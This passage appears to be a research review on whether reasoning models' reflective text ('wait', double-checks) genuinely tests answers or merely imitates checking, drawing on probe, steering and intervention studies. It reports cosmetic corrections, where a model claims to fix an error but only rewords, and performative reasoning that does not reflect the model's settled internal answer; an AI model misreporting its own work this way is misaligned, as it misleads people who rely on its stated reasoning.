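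Kou and colleagues have evidence that a model can also improve as it stops writing "wait". They trained a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,", until it wrote "wait" about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After they applied reinforcement learning, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word was absent from a sample of three million tokens. Many of the early responses had hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which could have favored shorter text without "wait". But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a much higher limit, the word still nearly disappeared, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

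## Does reflection test the answer or only repeat it?

Reflection sometimes tests an answer and sometimes only repeats it. A model often settles on an answer internally long before writing it, and changing a written check often doesn't change the answer. But models also react to real errors, and they correct more answers than a habit of expressing doubt would explain.

### Three views of reflection

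On what could be called the verification view, the model does what its reflection text describes: it examines its answer and changes it if something is wrong. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Understanding Aha Moments* for the claim that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing. It also describes work by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that models that already verified and backtracked gained more from reinforcement learning than models that didn't.

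On the imitation view, models have learned to write text that sounds like checking without actually checking their answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found "wait" and "Aha" in the output of DeepSeek's base model, and they argue that reflection is often superficial and fails to improve results.

The mixed view is that reflection tests the answer on some problems and only repeats it on others. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states this view most explicitly. It argues that whether a model's reasoning is empty depends on how hard the task is for that model.

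| | Verification view | Imitation view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and repairs | Repairs clearly outnumber losses | Few changes, split about evenly | Repairs dominate on some problems, little changes on others |
| Internal signals | The internal answer shifts when a check finds an error | Checks appear whether or not the answer is settled, and nothing shifts | Shifts occur only while the answer is unsettled |
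| Interventions | Altering a check alters the answer | Altering a check has no effect | The effect varies between problems |

The flip counts somewhat favor the verification view, since unprompted reflection gives a small net gain and 68% of the flips in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's second-pass experiment on mathematics corrected wrong answers. They don't rule out the mixed view, which also predicts a small net gain.

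### A check that changes nothing can still be real

Over 90% of the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted left the answer unchanged. This is weak evidence for the imitation view, because most of the answers were right to begin with. On MATH-500, a perfect checker would have corrected all 39 of Qwen3-8B's wrong first answers and confirmed everything else, yet it would have changed the answer in only 1.3% of reflections.

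A check is real if it could have come out differently. When a model adds 48, 27 and 16 again and gets 91, it has tested the answer, provided that a wrong total would at least sometimes have made it reconsider. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this verdict if the answer is right / chance of this verdict if the answer is wrong

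Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a check approves 98% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these approval rates is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6. The check approves 784 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so an approved answer has an 87% chance of being right, up from 80% before the check. It rejects 16 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has a 17% chance of being right. The check misses most errors, but its verdicts still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it approved both equally often, the ratio would be 1 and its verdicts would give no information about correctness, however careful its reasoning sounded.

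By this standard, the word "wait" carried information in Kou and colleagues' planted-error test. The model wrote it about three times as often after an error as after correct work, a difference that pure imitation does not easily explain.

### Has the model settled on an answer before it checks?

Boppana and colleagues looked for the final answer inside DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b while the models were still reasoning. They tested both models on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,280 multiple-choice questions that cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall.

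Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer from partial traces in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They also cut the trace short and forced the model to answer, and they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and identify the answer if the text had committed to one. When the probe can predict the final answer well before Gemini can identify it, the model has settled on an answer that its text doesn't show yet. They call such text performative.

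They measured performativity as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On the recall questions in MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the start and the reader's accuracy rose to match it later, while on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, both rose together. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

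One of R1's traces is an example of empty checking. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% to option B before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

To test whether reconsideration is linked to doubt, the researchers sorted R1's MMLU-Redux traces by the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 traces, that confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Gemini then labeled every step that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realization.

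| Events per 1,000 steps | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 15 | 33 |
| Realizations | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracks | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 20 | 45 |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. These moments were a little over twice as common in the less confident traces, and if both groups had traces of equal length, about a quarter of the moments would still come from the high-confidence group. A model that only imitated human writing could also produce this difference if it had learned that people write "wait" more often on difficult questions.

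Timing would be better evidence, because a working check should change the internal answer when it finds a problem. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of a reconsideration. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered twice as often after a jump as in stretches without one, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the reconsideration seemed to come before the jump. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window and the jump, so they don't favor any of the three views.

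A missing jump is weak evidence, since a check that confirms a right answer would not make the probe switch. A check can also overturn an answer that the model has apparently settled on. In another trace, about what a line of Python code outputs, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

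The researchers also used the probe to stop traces early. R1 kept 97% of its accuracy with 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, though they used a lower confidence threshold there. The two kinds of question look much more alike by tokens saved than by the figures 0.417 and 0.012.

### Can the model tell a right answer from a wrong one?

Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that checks its work also needs some internal sign of whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a sign in QwQ and five R1-Distill models.

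They split each trace at expressions such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each piece. They then trained a probe to predict the grade from the model's activations at the end of the piece. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most probes scored above 0.7. The best score, above 0.9, was for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME problems, but it was measured on just 104 answers to 25 problems.

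The signal only partly carried over between subjects. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on grade-school problems scored 0.80 on the harder MATH problems but 0.56 on logic puzzles, which is close to guessing. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on a conventional Llama model of the same size did much worse. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal.

A probe could score well without detecting errors. Right answers come mostly from easy problems, so if the activations encode a problem's difficulty, the probe can predict a right answer without any information about the answer itself. The paper gives some reason to suspect this, because the probe's accuracy was already within 14 points of its 79% peak only a tenth of the way through the text leading to an answer. Testing whether the probe can separate right from wrong answers to the same problem would settle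 the matter.

Even a real signal helps only if the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer the probe scored above a threshold.

| Stopping rule on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | none |
| Probe above 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

They conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but fails to use this information. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the model doesn't use it to decide when to stop. The model could still use it to choose which answer to keep. The stable accuracy fits that possibility, since the model kept reasoning after high-scoring answers without losing more correct answers than it gained.

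Stopping at a score threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4% accuracy, while the cruder rule of stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave roughly 82.5% with about the same number of tokens. So the text after a low-scoring answer added several points of accuracy, and the text after a high-scoring one added almost nothing. The mixed view predicts this, although some of the text after low-scoring answers will have been new attempts at the problem rather than checks.

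### Does altering a check alter the answer?

If a check matters, a different result in the check should sometimes lead to a different answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this one sentence at a time. They changed the numbers in a sentence by 1, 2 or 3, stopped the trace there and measured the probability that the model would give its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text altered as well:

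score = ½ × (|effect with earlier text intact| + |effect with earlier text altered|)

Each effect is the probability of the original answer when the sentence is left alone, minus its probability when the sentence is altered. In the school-trip example, suppose the model first works out 91 and then checks it. If the working is intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 91 only from 99% to 98%, because the model can still rely on the working. If the working has been altered, the check is the only sound calculation left, so altering it too might lower the probability from 70% to 20%. The effects are 0.01 and 0.50, and the score is their average, 0.255.

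Zhao and colleagues call a sentence decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's sentences were decorative, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these sentences were checks. In one trace, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of that check was decorative. But most decorative sentences were ordinary calculations, so steps other than reflection can also have little effect.

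A low score can also reflect good judgment. In another example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Replacing the check with false algebra changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion. But the derivation before the check was sound, so the model was right to ignore the false algebra. The model also had to answer immediately, so it couldn't investigate the contradiction. The test shows that the final answer didn't depend on the check, but not that the model would have missed an error of its own.

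*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) applies a cleaner version of the idea to models that handle images. When a model writes that it will look at the picture again, the researchers swap the picture for a different one. A model that looks again should react to the change, but the paper reports that models consistently fail to. The researchers also made the swap at points where models had begun to re-examine the image unprompted, to check that their prompts weren't causing the failure. This is some of the best evidence for the imitation view, though looking at an image again may be harder for these models than redoing a sum.

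### Making a model use its own check

Zhao and colleagues also tried to change how much a model relies on a given sentence, using a technique called steering. They took the average activations for high-scoring sentences, subtracted the average for sentences that scored zero, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed a chosen sentence.

One experiment began with cases where a model gave the right answer even though one sentence contained a planted error. Steering R1-Distill-Qwen-7B toward using that sentence made between 50% and 56% of its right answers wrong, depending on the problem set. Adding a random direction of the same strength changed at most 4%. The difference shows that the steering affected whether the model used the sentence.

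They then collected cases where altering earlier text had led a model to a wrong answer, even though its trace also contained a correct check. Steering the model toward the check corrected about 51% of these answers at best, so in those cases the model had been able to use the check but hadn't.

The 51% comes from the model's best-performing layer, which makes the method look better. It also needs a comparison with random steering, because in a related test that also measured changes from wrong to right, steering in random directions corrected 21% to 77% of answers.

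The two experiments also show a limit to making models rely more on their checks. Steering produced repairs when it was toward a correct check and losses when it was toward a faulty sentence. A model that relied more on everything it wrote while reflecting would therefore produce more repairs and more losses.

### What models do when told of an error

Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake early in the trace, so the model didn't have to detect the mistake itself. It truly corrected most such mistakes during its first solution but few during later ones, where it mostly changed only the wording. Even during the first solution, 32.4% of responses changed only the wording, while just 0.5% made no correction at all.

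A cosmetic correction, in which the model claims to fix an error but doesn't, is close to what the imitation view describes. Jiang and colleagues also found that the model's unprompted reflection weakened between its first solution and its last. It reflected 62.5% less often, and the depth at which it examined errors fell by 82.1%.

However, every warning in this test was true, so a model that rewrote whatever it was told to would do well. The same model would ruin correct work if the warning were false. The test would also need false warnings to measure whether the model checks a warning before acting on it.

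Chen and colleagues got a more hopeful result from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. They took 62 cases in which a model had reached a wrong answer and its own final check had failed to correct it. They cut the trace after the first wrong answer, then used instructions and examples to have the model identify what caused the error, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%).

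So the models could solve most of these problems, but their usual checks had not used that ability. It's much less clear that the richer reflection is why they succeeded. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a plain second attempt, and R1 had correctly answered 96% of the MATH problems and 87% of the AIME problems in their main dataset, so a fresh start might also have fixed many of the 62. All the answers were also known to be wrong, so the method could not turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. It could do real harm if the original answer were correct, because it would still ask the model to explain the cause of an error.

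### Does training on reflection teach checking?

If reflection were a skill that models learn from examples, training on more of it should help them correct more wrong answers. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on six versions of the same reasoning traces, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers, respectively. Each version contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

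Models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 percentage points more accurate in their final answers than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace.

The training data could hardly have taught the model to correct wrong answers. Kang and colleagues kept only traces that still ended correctly after the cut, which implies that the added reflections went from one right answer to another. Surprisingly, training on these confirmations improved first answers more than training on the same amount of text about new problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that the confirmations show the model other ways to solve a problem. If so, many confirmations contain actual mathematics and not just expressions of doubt, whatever their effect on the answer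 in their own trace.

For a more direct test, the researchers found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a trace with a repair and a trace that was right throughout. They varied the share of problems for which they used the trace with a repair, and measured how often a right candidate answer followed a wrong one.

| Training traces with a repair | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
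| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

More repairs in the training data did not lead to more repairs by the model. This fits the imitation view, that a model learns to copy the wording of a repair without learning how to make one. But the two models reached only about 26% and 44% accuracy, so many of their remaining errors may have been on problems they couldn't solve. Repair can also be trained by other means. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise Gemini 1.5 Flash's repair rate on finished answers from 9.7% to 14.5%.

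Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They conclude that this training mainly improves the first attempt.

That is true of the total, but it slightly understates what reflection does, because better first answers leave fewer errors to repair. If first answers improve from 60% to 67.7% correct and the gain from reflection goes from 2.0 to 2.1 points, the net gain per wrong first answer rises from 5.0% (2.0/40) to 6.5% (2.1/32.3). Reflection could have become somewhat better at finding errors without making much difference to accuracy.

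### Real checks that miss part of the problem

A genuine check can still miss an error if it covers only part of the problem. Suppose the school-trip problem also mentions that five pupils are ill and stay at home. A model that only adds 48, 27 and 16 again will confirm the total of 91, but it won't notice that it should have subtracted the five absent pupils to get 86.

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found this kind of partial checking when models judged scientific claims against evidence. They wrote false claims in which the evidence supported the most prominent part and the error was in a less obvious part. All eight commercial models they tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 60.6% of the new ones.

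The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a conventional model, check its own answers to about 400 AIME and GPQA-Diamond problems. They counted a rejection as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the actual error. Only 25.6% of its rejections on AIME and 25.3% on GPQA-Diamond were valid. In the rest, the model had either rejected a right answer or given the wrong reason for rejecting a wrong one. Instructing the model to accept an answer only if every condition had support raised the valid share to 29.0% on AIME and 27.3% on GPQA-Diamond.

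These results are compatible with partial checking but don't show which conditions the model skipped. In the main experiment, stricter instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more false claims but also more true ones, so they affected its tendency to reject claims more than its ability to tell true from false. The same change in a model reviewing its own answers would lead it to fix more wrong answers but also to change more correct ones, which is a reason not to expect much from stricter instructions.

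Agrawal and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by another model. Small models attempted each problem four times, and where the attempts disagreed, a checker examined the solutions without seeing how many votes each had. When the small models checked their own solutions, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a simple majority vote. When a stronger model checked the same solutions with the same instructions, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with the majority vote. Across 2,918 cases, the stronger model corrected 148 wrong answers and replaced 4 correct answers with wrong ones.

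The small models judged their own solutions sound about ten times as often as the stronger checker did. Because they approved so often, their approval is weak evidence that a solution is correct. The checker was also more capable, so the experiment can't separate the small models' bias toward their own work from their weaker mathematical ability. It does show that their verdicts were at fault, because everything else stayed the same.

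### Where reflection does real work

The verification view can't easily explain why R1 repeatedly went through four options when its answer never changed, why models write correct checks and then ignore them, or why they make corrections that change only the wording. The imitation view can't easily explain why "wait" follows planted errors so much more often than correct work, or why cutting reflection short lowers accuracy mainly when a probe rates the answer as doubtful. The mixed view is consistent with all these findings, but because it allows for both real and empty checks, it could fit almost any result unless it predicts where each kind will occur.

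The usual prediction is that the effect of reflection depends on how difficult the question is. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this with prompted reflection on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The researchers grouped questions by how hard people found them and by how many of the model's sampled answers were right before reflection. On medium questions, reflection helped when most or all of the answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right. On hard questions, it usually helped unless all the answers were right.

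Part of this pattern would appear even if answers changed at random, because changes can only lower accuracy when every original answer is right and can't lower it when every one is wrong. The difference between medium and hard questions with the same share of right answers is more informative, and it favors the mixed view.

How settled the answer is inside the model seems to be a better predictor than difficulty of whether reflection will test it. Boppana and colleagues found that smaller R1-Distill models were less performative than R1 on the same MMLU-Redux questions, so a small model can need real reasoning to answer a question that a large model can answer without it. How settled the answer is may also vary between attempts at the same problem. This could help explain why some of the traces that Wolf and colleagues reopened went from no right answers to nearly all right, while others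 stayed the same or got worse. Researchers can measure how settled the answer is before the check begins, so they can test whether it predicts the outcome.

For correct-to-incorrect flips, the most useful measurement would be a correctness probe's reading just before the model drops the right answer. A high reading would mean the model dropped the answer despite an internal signal that it was right, and better use of that signal might prevent such flips. If the reading is low, the answer was probably closer to a lucky guess, and the model had no good reason to keep it.
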